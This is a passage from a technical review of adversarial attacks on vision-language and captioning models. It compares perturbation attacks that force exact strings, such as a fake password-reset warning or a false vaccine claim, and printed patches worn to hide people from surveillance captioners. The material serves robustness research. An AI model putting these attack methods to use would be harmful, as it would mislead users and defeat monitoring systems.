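The clean examples never lowered the success rate. At 1/255 they made almost no difference, and at 4/255 the attack succeeded slightly more often with them for the vaccination sentence.

OpenFlamingo's design may explain why. Each piece of text cross-attends only to the nearest image before it, so the new caption gets image features directly only from the query image. The clean example images can affect it only indirectly, through the text that follows them. The model does use the example captions to predict each later word, but the attacker computes the perturbation with those captions already in the prompt and can compensate for them. Schlarmann and Hein didn't test whether a perturbation made for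 one set of examples still works with another, so their result applies to an attacker who knows the whole prompt.

When the attacker could alter the example images too, success on the password sentence rose from 53.2% to 86.0%. The attacker could then change five times as many colour values, with the same limit on each. The size of the gain suggests that the indirect route through the example captions is strong. This attacker is less realistic, however, because captioning services normally choose their own examples. The attack would be more realistic if the service picked examples automatically from a collection to which anyone could upload pictures.

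### Were the changes smaller than in 2017?

A change of 1/255 is hard to see, but it isn't clearly smaller than the changes in Show-and-Fool. To compare the two attacks, one can express both changes as a root-mean-square change per colour value, an average that gives larger changes more weight.

This average was 0.54 of an 8-bit step for Show-and-Fool's whole-caption attack, which used 299-by-299-pixel images with values from −1 to 1.

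This calculation assumes that OpenFlamingo receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for its CLIP encoder, with colour values from 0 to 1. One 8-bit step is 1/255, so the average change per colour value is at most one step with a budget of 1/255 and four steps with a budget of 4/255. The actual average may be lower because APGD can change a value by less than the full budget.

| Attack | Average change per colour value, in 8-bit steps |
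|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, whole caption | 0.54 |
| OpenFlamingo at 1/255 | At most 1 |
| OpenFlamingo at 4/255 | At most 4 |

Show-and-Fool's changes were therefore about half the maximum size that the smaller OpenFlamingo budget allows. The comparison isn't quite even, because Show-and-Fool's penalty keeps shrinking the perturbation, while APGD doesn't penalize changes within its limit. Schlarmann and Hein found that APGD often changed the image more than necessary. At 4/255, the password attack remained strong when they kept only the largest 60% of the changes and set the rest to zero, though at 1/255 it needed more of them.

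The targets also differ, so these figures can't show whether the newer model is easier to attack. In 2017, nearly invisible changes to an image could force an ordinary photo caption. By 2023, they could also force a security warning or a false claim about vaccines.

### Exact strings on newer models

OpenFlamingo is now an old model, and Schlarmann and Hein tested only two target captions on it at scale. They had seen similar vulnerability in an earlier version built on a different language model, LLaMA. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on LLaVA while testing more robust image encoders. Other researchers have since made several newer open models output exact strings.

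Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, tried a harder task on LLaVA, which was to make one altered image produce the same sentence, an invitation to download a guide from a website, whatever the user typed. They optimised the image over a large set of instructions, rounded it to whole 8-bit steps, and tested it on 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation, counting only exact matches. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, give the success rate at 4/255 as 94%. This is a share of instructions, not images, so it isn't directly comparable with the OpenFlamingo figures. At the smallest budget they tried, Bailey and colleagues found no image that worked in up to 12 hours of optimisation on one graphics card.

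Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, made LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL output chosen sentences. Like Show-and-Fool, their attack, VMA, uses a change of variable to avoid clipping, but its formula also keeps every colour value within the perturbation budget. In their tests on LLaVA, ordinary PGD failed to produce the target outputs.

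They combined ten images, ten targets and five prompts, and report an average success rate of about 90%. GPT-4o judged success by whether the target had manipulated the output, so the rate doesn't measure exact matches. The results for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. Their examples do include exact matches in reply to captioning prompts. When asked for a brief caption of a picture of pasta cooking, all four models wrote "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together."

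*Attention Hijacking*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, uses the stricter test, counting only outputs that match the target character for character. Its five targets range from the single word "None." to a 17-word refusal. The table gives the results for 100 images at a budget of 16/255, when the model was asked the same question that the attacker had used during optimisation.

| Model | PGD | VMA | Attention Hijacking |
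|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

The two attacks other than PGD forced Qwen2.5-VL to output exact strings in most cases. It resisted PGD much better than the other models did, largely because PGD's search was weak. On a second set of images, VMA succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL only 31.0% of the time, while Attention Hijacking succeeded 92.0% of the time.

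Attention Hijacking adds a term to the loss that makes the target words depend more on the image than on the question. Wang, Liu and colleagues designed this term to keep the attack working when the question changes, and it doesn't seem to matter for the original question. In a test on InternVL-2.5 with one target, the attack still succeeded every time without the term. Without the gradual reduction in step size, the success rate fell to 90%. APGD reduces its step size for much the same reason, to avoid jumping past a good result.

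Attacks with the same target succeeded on 92% of images at 4/255 and on all of them at 16/255. JPEG compression lowered the success rate at 16/255 to 76%, so even these larger changes don't reliably survive ordinary image processing. The test didn't try budgets below 4/255, so it doesn't show whether these models would also produce exact target sentences at 1/255.

Most of these newer exact-match results come from questions and instructions, and an attack that forces a model's answer doesn't necessarily force its caption. Zhang and colleagues attacked the more recent Qwen3-VL with one-word targets such as "dog", optimising each image for the question "What is the main object in this image?" The attack worked best on that question. When they asked for a one-sentence description of the same image, the model no longer described the target as the main object. They also tested whether the model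 would name the target, confirm that it was present and deny that the original object was there. The share of images that passed all three checks stayed at about 24% as the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. An attacker who wants a particular caption should therefore optimise for a captioning prompt, as Schlarmann and Hein did.

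## Captioning compared with question answering, 2017 to 2026

Researchers often attack the same model on captions and on questions such as "What color is the plane?", and some have found that captions suffer much more. Cui and colleagues concluded from such a difference that the text in a prompt helps protect the model. Their reasoning treats captioning as the unprotected case, and it needs four premises:

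1. A captioning prompt contains no information about the particular image, while a question does. "What color is the plane?" gives away that there is a plane.
2. The attack is equally strong in both tasks.
3. The two scores measure damage in the same way, so keeping 80% of one means the same as keeping 80% of the other.
4. A model that couldn't see the image would score about zero in both tasks.

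If all four hold, the difference in damage measures what the text adds. There is good reason to doubt all but the first.

A question might protect the model by helping it use whatever the attack has left intact in the image, or simply by making the answer easy to guess without the image. LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question, so the attacked features are the same whatever the user asks. The question can only change what the language model does with them.

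### Dense captions and questions in 2017

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) made targeted attacks on both captioning and question answering in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, a later version of the question-answering study mentioned earlier. For captioning, they attacked DenseCap, which finds regions in an image, ranks them by confidence and writes a short caption for each. They left the regions in place and tried to make DenseCap give them all the same caption. In one picture, DenseCap still located the plates but described them as "a window on a building".

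They tried five target captions on 1,000 images each. In all but 17 of the 5,000 cases, at least one of DenseCap's five most confident captions resembled the target closely enough to score above 0.15 on METEOR, a threshold Aafaq and colleagues later used too. Exact matches were less common, though for three of the five targets the most confident caption matched more than half the time.

The question-answering attacks targeted two models, MCB and N2NMN, that choose an answer from a fixed list. The experiment paired each of 6,000 questions and answers from a standard dataset with five unrelated pictures, and the attack forced the intended answer in 94% to 96% of cases. Questions were easier to attack than captions when captions had to match the target exactly, but slightly harder when captions were scored with the more lenient METEOR measure. The tasks differ too much for a closer comparison,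 since DenseCap has to write several words while MCB and N2NMN pick a single label.

The study also found one way a question does limit the attacker. When Xu and colleagues chose target answers of the wrong type, such as a number for a question about color, the attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. They attribute this to a language prior, a tendency learned in training to give answers that suit the wording of the question. In another test, success depended on the question and the answer, and hardly at all on the image. Of ten question-answer pairs tried on 5,000 images, nine worked on every image and the tenth worked on none.

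The question gives only narrow protection. In one example, "What animal is next to the man?" kept MCB from giving the target answer, "partly", but the model still didn't name an animal. Its top answers were "yes", "middle" and "on wall", each with a probability below 5%. When the team picked 100 plausible but wrong targets, the kind most attackers would want, the attack succeeded every time on both models.

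### The case for protection

Cui and colleagues made untargeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, an instruction-following variant of BLIP-2, working only through the models' image encoders. For the captioning test, they pushed the image's features away from the average features of five human captions. For VQA v2, a large set of everyday questions about COCO photographs, they pushed the features away from a phrase naming the main object, such as "a photo of a sheep". For the other question sets, they pushed them away from a caption LLaVA had written for the clean image.

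The evaluation scored captions by retrieval. The model captioned the attacked image, and the dataset was then searched for the caption most similar to the model's. The model scored a point if the match was one of the five captions people had written for that image. The table gives results for PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Task | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked | Kept by LLaVA | Kept by InstructBLIP |
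|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval | 36.6 | 13.1 | 36% | 5% |
| "What is the main object in this image?" | 87.5 | 48.3 | 55% | 23% |
| VQA v2 | 78.4 | 64.4 | 82% | 74% |
| TextVQA, about writing in pictures | 62.1 | 51.4 | 83% | 77% |
| POPE, about whether an object is present | 85.6 | 73.1 | 85% | 78% |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 71.6 | 68.8 | 96% | 90% |

BLIP-2 followed the same pattern and kept 4% of its caption score and 76% of its VQA v2 score. In the row about the main object, the question is the same for every image, like a captioning prompt, and the attack was the same as for VQA v2. Both models still did much worse on this question than on VQA v2, so caption length alone does not explain the gap between captioning and VQA v2.

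Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an attack does less damage when the question is about something other than the attack's target. After an attack on the word "sheep", LLaVA may misidentify the sheep but still answer correctly about the weather. Second, extra text helps the model directly, as when a ScienceQA question comes with a paragraph of background.

To test the second explanation, Cui and colleagues added a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt and asked again for the main object. LLaVA's accuracy under attack rose from 48% to 74%, and BLIP-2's from 29% to 88%. However, the description nearly gives away the answer. BLIP-2 scored even higher, 95%, when a much stronger attack had destroyed almost all the useful image information, and they suspect it was just repeating the description. In a version that doesn't reveal the answer, they asked about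 20 possible objects one at a time, each with its own description, and took the object with the highest confidence. LLaVA then scored 65% under attack, but choosing among 20 objects is easier than naming one freely, and its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 88% to 98%.

### Attacks computed with the question included

Unlike an encoder-only attack, an attack with white-box access to the whole model can include the question in the optimisation and optimise directly against the correct answer. Schlarmann and Hein did this to OpenFlamingo in untargeted attacks with 500 APGD iterations and a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the budget in the table above. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, fell from 34.7% to 1.9%, and CIDEr on COCO captions fell from 84.0 to 9.6. These are 6% and 11% of the original scores, so question answering was not visibly more robust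 than captioning. Clean example images and captions had not made targeted attacks on this model harder either.

Two later studies ran similar attacks on LLaVA-style models with the standard CLIP encoder: *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026). The second adds a stronger attack. The table gives the share of the average clean score that each model kept under attack. The captions come from COCO and Flickr30k, and the questions from OK-VQA and VizWiz, plus TextVQA and VQA v2 for LLaVA.

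| Study | Attack | Budget | Captions kept | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | One gradient step (FGSM) | 8/255 | 78% | 76% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 12% | 29% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 6% | 24% |
| Malik and colleagues | APGD, 100 steps | 4/255 | 10% | 26% |
| Malik and colleagues | APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 5% | 23% |
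| Malik and colleagues | APGD-Ensemble | 8/255 | 1% | 0% |
| Schlarmann and Hein (OpenFlamingo) | APGD, 500 steps | 1/255 | 12% | 9% |

LLaVA shows no gap between captioning and question answering under the weakest attack, a clear gap under the intermediate ones and none under the strongest. If the text gave lasting protection, the gap should remain under the strongest attack. The simplest explanation is that a single 100-step APGD run comes much closer to its full effect on captions than on questions.

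The ensemble closes the gap by searching more thoroughly. A single APGD run steers the model away from one human caption or answer. The ensemble tries several, drops the images on which the model already scores badly, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. Trying several answers probably matters more for question answering because the scoring accepts several human answers. If the attack steers the model away from only "couch", the model may output "sofa" and still get credit. Precision may matter too, because when a model assigns nearly all the probability to a one-word answer, the gradient is close to zero and low-precision arithmetic can round it to zero. A caption usually has at least a few less certain words that provide a usable gradient.

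### Warnings and random text in the prompt

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested whether changing the text of the prompt could protect LLaVA. For captioning, they told the model that the image was or might be adversarially perturbed, or put a random string or sentence before the prompt. For question answering, they also tried rephrasing and lengthening the question. They report substantial improvements, and say that warning the model that the image *might* be perturbed was among the best changes for both tasks.

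Random text improved captions about as much as that warning did, so the model probably wasn't acting on the warning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the model attends more closely when it has difficulty relating its inputs to each other. They seem to have computed each perturbation for the original prompt, so a simpler explanation is that any change of wording made the perturbation slightly less effective. An attacker can avoid this by optimising the image over many prompts, as Bailey and colleagues did.

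Malik and colleagues retested the two warnings and both kinds of random text on captions under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255. All four helped only marginally on LLaVA with standard CLIP, but they helped more when the image encoder was itself resistant to attacks. So changing the prompt may be worthwhile against weak attacks, but it can't make up for image features that an attacker has thoroughly corrupted.

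### Answers that need no picture

Some of the questions a model still answers correctly after an attack can be answered without the image. Cui and colleagues give the example "Why is the cow laying down?", which LLaVA answered correctly with "Resting" after an attack. They also acknowledge that the text in ScienceQA is often enough to find the answer. A model can keep most of its score on such questions without using the image.

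To correct for this, one can subtract the score that the model gets from the text alone:

corrected share kept = (attacked score − text-only score) / (clean score − text-only score)

Half of the correct answers on POPE are "yes", so guessing scores 50%. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.6% under attack, so it kept 44% of its margin above guessing and 78% of its raw accuracy. LLaVA kept 65% of its margin and 85% of its raw accuracy.

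For the other question sets, the score to subtract is the one the model gets with the picture removed or replaced by a blank one. Cui and colleagues don't report this score, but they also tested a stronger attack, with a budget of 51/255, that left the image encoders nearly useless at matching most pictures with their descriptions. The score after that attack is a rough stand-in for the text-only score. On ScienceQA, LLaVA scored 71.6 with clean images, 68.8 after the normal attack and 64.8 after the strong one. Subtracting 64.8 from the other two scores gives a corrected share of 4.0 out of 6.8, or 59%, instead of 96%.

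| Model and task | Share kept | Corrected share kept |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, caption retrieval | 36% | 28% |
| LLaVA, VQA v2 | 82% | 48% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 96% | 59% |
| InstructBLIP, caption retrieval | 5% | 5% |
| InstructBLIP, VQA v2 | 74% | 41% |
| InstructBLIP, ScienceQA | 90% | 18% |

These corrected figures are approximate. If the strong attack left some useful image information, the true text-only score is lower and the model kept more than the table suggests. The true score is higher, and the model kept less, if the attack misled the model. ScienceQA is especially sensitive to this error because the picture adds so little to the score. Still, much of the apparent resistance on questions seems to come from answers that never depended on the picture. Guessing doesn't fully explain the gap between captions and questions, since some gap remains in every row.

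How much an attack lowers accuracy depends heavily on the type of answer, even within one dataset. In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked InstructBLIP on 32 images with 50 VQA v2 questions each. When the attack used the same questions as the test, overall accuracy fell from 78.0% to 42.4%. The model kept 75% of its score on yes/no questions and 73% on counting questions, but only 26% on all the others. Cui and colleagues had found a similar pattern in LLaVA, whose accuracy fell most on questions such as "What animal" and "What color" and least on those beginning with "Is", "Has" or "Can". They argue that these yes/no questions usually concern the edges of the scene, which the attack didn't target. That may be part of the reason, but a model that answers yes/no questions at random is also right about half the time.

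The correction has a limit, because an attacker who knows the right answer to a yes/no question can push the model towards the other one and drive the score below the level of guessing. APGD-Ensemble reduced LLaVA's accuracy on VQA v2 to zero, although a model that ignored the picture and always said "yes" would have got many of the questions right. Under such an attack, the text-only score is no longer a lower bound, and the corrected share is negative.

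### Captions and answers have different scores

Caption retrieval is a more demanding test than question answering, which usually requires only one detail from the image. Even with clean images, LLaVA succeeded only 36.6% of the time, because its caption had to be closer to one of the five human captions of that image than to thousands of captions of other images. A caption such as "A dog on a couch" can be true and still fail if the dataset contains many images of dogs on couches.

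This difference alone could produce a gap of the size that Cui and colleagues found. Suppose an attack has an 18% chance of spoiling each detail of an image, independently of the others. A question about one detail then survives 82% of the time, which is the figure for VQA v2. A caption that needs five correct details to find its match survives 0.82⁵, or 37% of the time, almost exactly the figure for captions. The gap appears in this example even though the text gives no protection. The real number of details is unknown, and an attack won't spoil them independently, but the calculation shows that comparing the two percentages can be misleading.

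CIDEr scores are similarly hard to interpret. Because the score has no fixed maximum, losing half of it isn't the same as getting half the captions wrong. Low scores also need care. After an attack at 4/255, OpenFlamingo's captions on COCO scored 1.7, below the score of about 3 for human captions of random other pictures.

### Attacks aimed at one object or one kind of question

Cui and colleagues' other explanation is that the model still answers a question correctly if the question concerns something the attack didn't target. This explanation has much better support, but it also undermines their comparison, because the two tasks did not face equally strong attacks. The caption attack targeted a description of the whole scene, and the retrieval test measured how well the model described that scene. The VQA v2 attack targeted the main object, but many of the questions asked about something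 else.

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker doesn't know the question. With the usual loss, which pushes the model away from its answer, an attack using one random question about another picture left InstructBLIP with 62.8% accuracy. Using 25 random questions lowered this to 54.5%, compared with 42.4% when the attacker knew all the test questions. On these results alone, not knowing the question appears to weaken the attack.

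Most of that protection disappeared when Zhang and colleagues changed the loss. InstructBLIP's Q-former reads the question while condensing the image features into 32 vectors, so the question affects which image information reaches the language model, unlike in LLaVA. The new loss is computed without the final answer and pushes the Q-former's output as far as possible from its output for the clean image. With this loss, a single random question was enough to lower accuracy to 45.7%. Zhang and colleagues also report that images attacked this way with questions make captions worse.

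An attacker can also choose which questions the attack affects. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from extracting private information from photographs while keeping the photographs useful. They optimised each image so that BLIP-2 would answer "Unknown" to private questions, such as those about names and ages, but answer ordinary questions as before. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the model answered "Unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions and gave nearly the same answer as before to 92.4% of the ordinary ones. The optimisation used only a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the ordinary ones, so the effect carried over to the others.

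BLIP-2 would appear very robust if these images were tested only with ordinary questions. Bai and colleagues also ran a simpler attack that used only the private questions and did not try to preserve the other answers. It forced "Unknown" for 84.0% of the private questions and still left 82.0% of the ordinary answers nearly unchanged. A high share of correct answers under attack may therefore reflect the attacker's goal much more than the model's robustness.

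### The same words forced under both kinds of prompt

Nearly all the figures so far come from untargeted attacks and measure how much of the model's output stays correct. Whether a question makes it harder to force chosen words is a separate issue, as the 2017 examples of the animal and "partly" showed. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* has the best available test of this. It tried to force the same short strings under both questions and captioning prompts, and counted only exact matches.

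Its attack, CroPA, is designed to work with any prompt. It optimises the image over ten prompts. Every few steps, it also adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt to make the target less likely, then optimises the image to produce the target anyway. The final test uses unaltered prompts. The table shows success rates on OpenFlamingo at 16/255. The general questions could apply to any picture ("Are there toys in the image?"), while the specific ones come from VQA v2 and concern the particular picture.

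| Target | General questions | Specific questions | Captioning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 92% | 98% | 34% |
| "metaphor" | 96% | 99% | 62% |
| "not sure" | 88% | 86% | 17% |
| "I am sorry" | 90% | 96% | 72% |
| "I do not know" | 70% | 80% | 4% |
| "I need a new phone" | 83% | 85% | 70% |

The attack made the model produce each of the study's twelve target texts less often under captioning prompts than under specific questions. It also succeeded less often under captioning prompts than under general questions for every target except "kidnap", where the rates were 90% for captioning and 88% for general questions. These results suggest that questions did not protect the model. On BLIP-2 the difference was small, and when the target was "unknown", the attack succeeded 90% of the time with specific questions and 84% with captioning prompts.

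Comparing the two kinds of question is more informative, because both mostly call for short answers. The attack succeeded more often with the specific questions for eleven of the twelve targets, even though those questions contain more information about the image. The differences are mostly small and the questions differ in other ways, but there is no sign here that including information about the image in the question protects the answer.

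Questions do not necessarily make a model more vulnerable. A one-word reply is a normal answer to a question but an odd caption, so "unknown" probably starts with a higher probability after a question. This can't be the full explanation, since "metaphor" is a strange answer to almost any question and still worked 99% of the time. The optimisation would also have favoured questions if its ten prompts included more questions than captioning prompts. Nonsense answers failed in 2017, so the success of "metaphor" suggests that language priors are a weaker barrier in models that can write any text, although the attacks and budgets differed.

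In untargeted attacks on the same model, captions were more vulnerable than answers, the reverse of the targeted results. When the attack used a single prompt and any change in the output counted as a success, it changed 76% of captions, 63% of answers to specific questions and 48% of answers to general ones. Output length may explain both results. A caption has many words, so at least one is likely to change, but it is hard to replace them all with an exact string. A short answer is less likely to change in an untargeted attack but easier to replace completely.

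### A fairer experiment

A fair test would change the text in the prompt and keep everything else the same, including the form of the output. For a photograph of a bus beside a river, the same model could receive four prompts:

| Text before "Describe this image in one sentence." | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | The usual captioning prompt |
| "Here is a picture for you." | Adds words but no information |
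| "This picture shows a bus." | Adds true information |
| "This picture shows a cake." | Adds false information |

All four prompts ask for a caption, so the same score would work for all of them. The difference in score between the bus prompt and the prompt without information would measure what true information adds. The cake prompt would show how far the model simply repeats the prompt.

The attacker would try to force the same targets under each prompt, such as an ordinary caption of another picture, a false warning and a web address. Before the attack, the experimenters should record how probable each target already is under each prompt, because a prompt that favours the target makes the attack easier. They should then compute one set of perturbations with the exact prompt, to test whether its text protects against an attacker who knows it, and another with only the usual captioning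 prompt, to test whether the text protects against an attacker who doesn't.

A test comparing prompts needs a perturbation budget small enough that the attack sometimes fails. At 4/255, the attack on OpenFlamingo forced "Please reset your password" every time, so no difference between prompts could have appeared. At 1/255, it succeeded about half the time after 500 iterations, so that budget would be a good starting point. The test should also include much longer runs, since a prompt that only slows the attack would otherwise appear to prevent it. With 500 images and a success rate near 50%, a difference of about six percentage points between two prompts would be unlikely to arise by chance.

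Exact matches would measure whether the attacker got the target sentence. To measure whether the caption still describes the real image, the experimenters could check how often it mentions the river, which none of the prompts reveals, and subtract how often the model mentions a river given the same prompt and a blank image. The bus would work poorly for this check because the model could copy it from the prompt. The experiment should also use a current model, since the two 2026 studies discussed here relied mainly on BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, both from 2023.

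## Visible and printed patches, 2022 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far change the whole image by a small amount. An attacker can instead change a small region and let the pixels inside it take any value. The altered image is then

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where p is the patch and m is a mask, equal to 1 for the pixels that the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. Anyone can see the change, but they may take it for a sticker or a print on a jacket.

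Patches suit the physical world better than faint noise. A change of one or two 8-bit steps would have to pass through a printer and a camera before reaching the model, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) explains that viewpoint shifts and camera noise make such attacks difficult. An attacker also can't adjust every pixel of a scene filmed by someone else's camera, but can add an object to it. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a printable patch for image classifiers that works in different scenes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance.

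In *Restricted‐Area Adversarial Example Attack for Image Captioning Model*, Kwon and Kim (2022) confined the noise to one area of a COCO image. They kept the noise as small as possible and worked only with digital images, so their attack lacks the strong changes that a printed patch needs.

### Why a classifier patch changes only part of a caption

In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) printed patches that people could wear. They imagine a burglar wearing one to fool a surveillance system that captions its video, so that the log reads "A bird is flying over a body of water". The attacker may want to replace the whole caption or only keep words such as "man" and "person" out of it.

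Zhang and colleagues first tried two patches that made the classifier ResNet-101 label pictures as "bus" or "bird". They pasted each patch onto 1,000 ImageNet pictures and captioned the results with Show, Attend and Tell, which used the same ResNet-101 as its encoder. The patches added "bus" to 40.4% of the captions and "bird" to 32.1%, but removed words for people in only about 11% of cases. One caption became "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass." As with the label attacks of 2018, the captions often still described the rest of the scene.

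Captioners that select regions first add another obstacle. Bottom-up Top-down (Up-Down) uses an object detector, Faster R-CNN, to select regions and passes only their features to the decoder, so a patch outside those regions has no direct effect on the caption. A patch designed to hide objects from a detector is therefore a poor starting point, because this attacker needs the detector to select the patch. Zhang and colleagues base this argument on the model's design. The patches that failed in their tests targeted a classifier, and the captioner in those tests doesn't select regions.

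### The losses behind CAPatch

CAPatch minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

caption loss + α · detection loss + β · attention loss + γ · smoothness loss

The caption loss is the margin loss from Show-and-Fool, with a margin of 1.

The detection loss applies only to captioners that use Faster R-CNN. It makes the detector propose more regions centred on the patch, increases their overlap with the patch, and raises their confidence scores so that the detector doesn't discard them. In one example, the number of selected regions containing the patch rose from two to four.

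The attention loss increases the weight that the decoder gives to the patch. If Aₜ is the total attention on regions that mostly cover the patch when the decoder writes word t, the loss is the sum of

max(−Aₜ, −0.35)

over the content words of the target, such as "bird" and "water". The optimiser raises the attention for each of these words until it reaches 0.35. Words such as "of" are left out of the sum because the decoder mostly infers them from the preceding words. The strength of this loss matters. In one street scene, a patch trained without it produced "A man is flying a kite in the water", and one trained with too much of it produced "A bird is flying over a bird".

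The smoothness loss penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. During training, the attack also pastes the patch at random places on many photographs and randomly varies its size, rotation, brightness and contrast.

### Results on digital images

Zhang and colleagues trained 18 patches, one for each combination of six target captions and three captioners. They tested the patches on 5,000 COCO images, using only images with people for the hiding attack. Each standard patch covered 150 by 150 pixels of a 600-by-600-pixel image, or 6.25% of its area.

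| Test | Show, Attend and Tell | SCST | Up-Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption, average of six targets | 90.3% | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Whole caption, lowest and highest target | 81.5% to 98.4% | 60.1% to 94.4% | 41.7% to 87.1% |
| Words for people hidden, average | 91.7% | 94.4% | 71.9% |
| Bird caption, patch covering 2.8% | 25.4% | 50.9% | 16.2% |
| Bird caption, patch covering 6.25% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 72.5% |
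| Bird caption, patch covering 11.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 89.1% |

The averages come from the results for individual captions, which don't quite match the paper's averages for Show, Attend and Tell. The paper also doesn't define how closely a caption had to match its target. The test probably required the target sentence or something very close to it, because a patch of random noise scored 0% on whole captions even though it must have spoiled some of them.

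Up-Down was the most resistant model, particularly in crowded scenes. The attack success rate was 69.5% for pictures with up to three objects and 37.1% for those with 30 or more, where the model has many regions to attend to besides the patch. For SCST, which reads a uniform grid, the rate fell from 95.0% when the largest object filled less than a tenth of the picture to 76.9% when it filled more than nine tenths.

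It isn't clear how much CAPatch's new losses contribute. When Zhang and colleagues trained patches with earlier methods, Show-and-Fool never produced the whole target caption, and the latent structural SVM did so in 10% to 30% of cases. But Show-and-Fool uses nearly the same caption loss as CAPatch, and its penalty on large changes may have limited its success. Zhang and colleagues give no success rates for CAPatch without the attention or detection loss.

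Zhang and colleagues also tested patches on captioners other than the one used for training. The whole caption transferred in 31.3% of cases on average, and the hiding attack in 70.1%. They conclude that the attack works without any prior information about the victim model, but they report transfer only between captioners with the same type of encoder.

### Printed and worn in front of a camera

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues printed the bird patch at 30 by 30 centimetres and attached it to the clothes of four men. They filmed each man for five seconds at each of five resolutions and ran SCST on the frames. The patch filled 5% of the picture at the default distance.

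| Video resolution | Whole caption forced | Words for people hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 360P | 16.7% | 76.8% |
| 480P | 68.9% | 86.5% |
| 720P | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| 1080P | 94.5% | 100% |
| 4K | 95.4% | 100% |

The paper's headline rate of 73.1% is the average of the middle column, so the risk is higher than that with a good camera and lower with a poor one.

**Distance.** One volunteer walked towards the camera, from 3.2 metres away to 0.9 metres. The attack produced the full target caption in over 80% of frames at distances up to 2.9 metres, where the patch filled 2.9% of the picture. It kept words for people out of the caption at a similar rate up to 3.2 metres. A longer lens extended these ranges to 8.7 and 9.6 metres respectively. With the normal lens, the same patch would fill about 0.7% of the picture at six metres.

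**Lighting.** The attack forced the whole caption in 78.7% of frames in a nearly dark hallway, at 2 lux. In three brighter indoor scenes, at 130 to 400 lux, the rate was 93% to 95%, and in one outdoor scene it was 98.7%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the patch's angle only digitally, by rotating it within the image by up to 10 degrees. Patches wider than 140 pixels kept success rates above 80%. This rotation doesn't reproduce the foreshortening that occurs when a camera is mounted high on a wall or off to one side.

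For the same target caption, printed patches did better than digital ones on all three captioners. On Up-Down, for example, the rate was 91.8% for printed patches filmed at 1080P and 72.5% for digital patches on COCO images. Printing is unlikely to have improved the patch, so the filmed scenes were probably easier to attack. The frames in a five-second video are also very similar, so the 20 videos in the main test are closer to 20 independent trials than to 3,000.

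Strong JPEG compression or blurring reduced the attack's success but also made ordinary captions worse. PatchCleanser, a defence for classifiers, covers different parts of the image and looks for an answer that stays the same. It helped only slightly because captions often change a little whichever part is covered.

### One pattern for every image on BLIP

Parekh attacked a transformer captioner, BLIP, with far smaller patches. BLIP divides a 384-by-384-pixel image into 576 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. CaptionFool counts 577, presumably including an extra vector that summarises the image and has no pixels of its own. It places the same pattern in the same few squares of every image:

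1. It runs BLIP on a batch of Flickr photographs with the target caption and averages the encoder's attention to get one weight for each square.
2. It finds the squares with the highest weights in each photograph and keeps the positions that occur most often across the batch.
3. Over 150 steps, it changes the pattern in those positions to make the target caption more probable, with a small extra term for attention.

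Parekh built the patterns from 20 Flickr images, tuned the settings on 50 others and tested each target on 50 COCO images. The table lists some of the inoffensive targets.

| Target word | 3 squares | 5 squares | 7 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| balloon | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| cake | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| colonel | 22% | 74% | 94% |
| wires | 10% | 86% | 94% |
| eschew | 34% | 62% | 94% |
| Average of all eleven words | 46% | 83% | 94% |

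With seven squares, the average was 94% to 96% across three word lists. Together, the squares cover 1.2% of the image, about a fifth of the area of a standard CAPatch. The patterns also worked on a different dataset from the one used to make them, which is good evidence that they don't depend on particular photographs.

Parekh describes the targets as "arbitrary" captions, but every target had the form "a picture of a [term]". BLIP's public code supplies "a picture of" as a fixed opening and removes it from the finished caption, so the attack probably had to force little more than one word. The paper doesn't define success, and its sample captions include "a balloon with a heart on it" and "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which contain the target word but don't match the target caption. The result therefore looks like a universal version of Show-and-Fool's one-keyword attack. The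 attack also succeeded with "eschew", a verb that makes no sense after "a picture of a", which suggests that it can force a wide range of words, but the experiment didn't test whole sentences.

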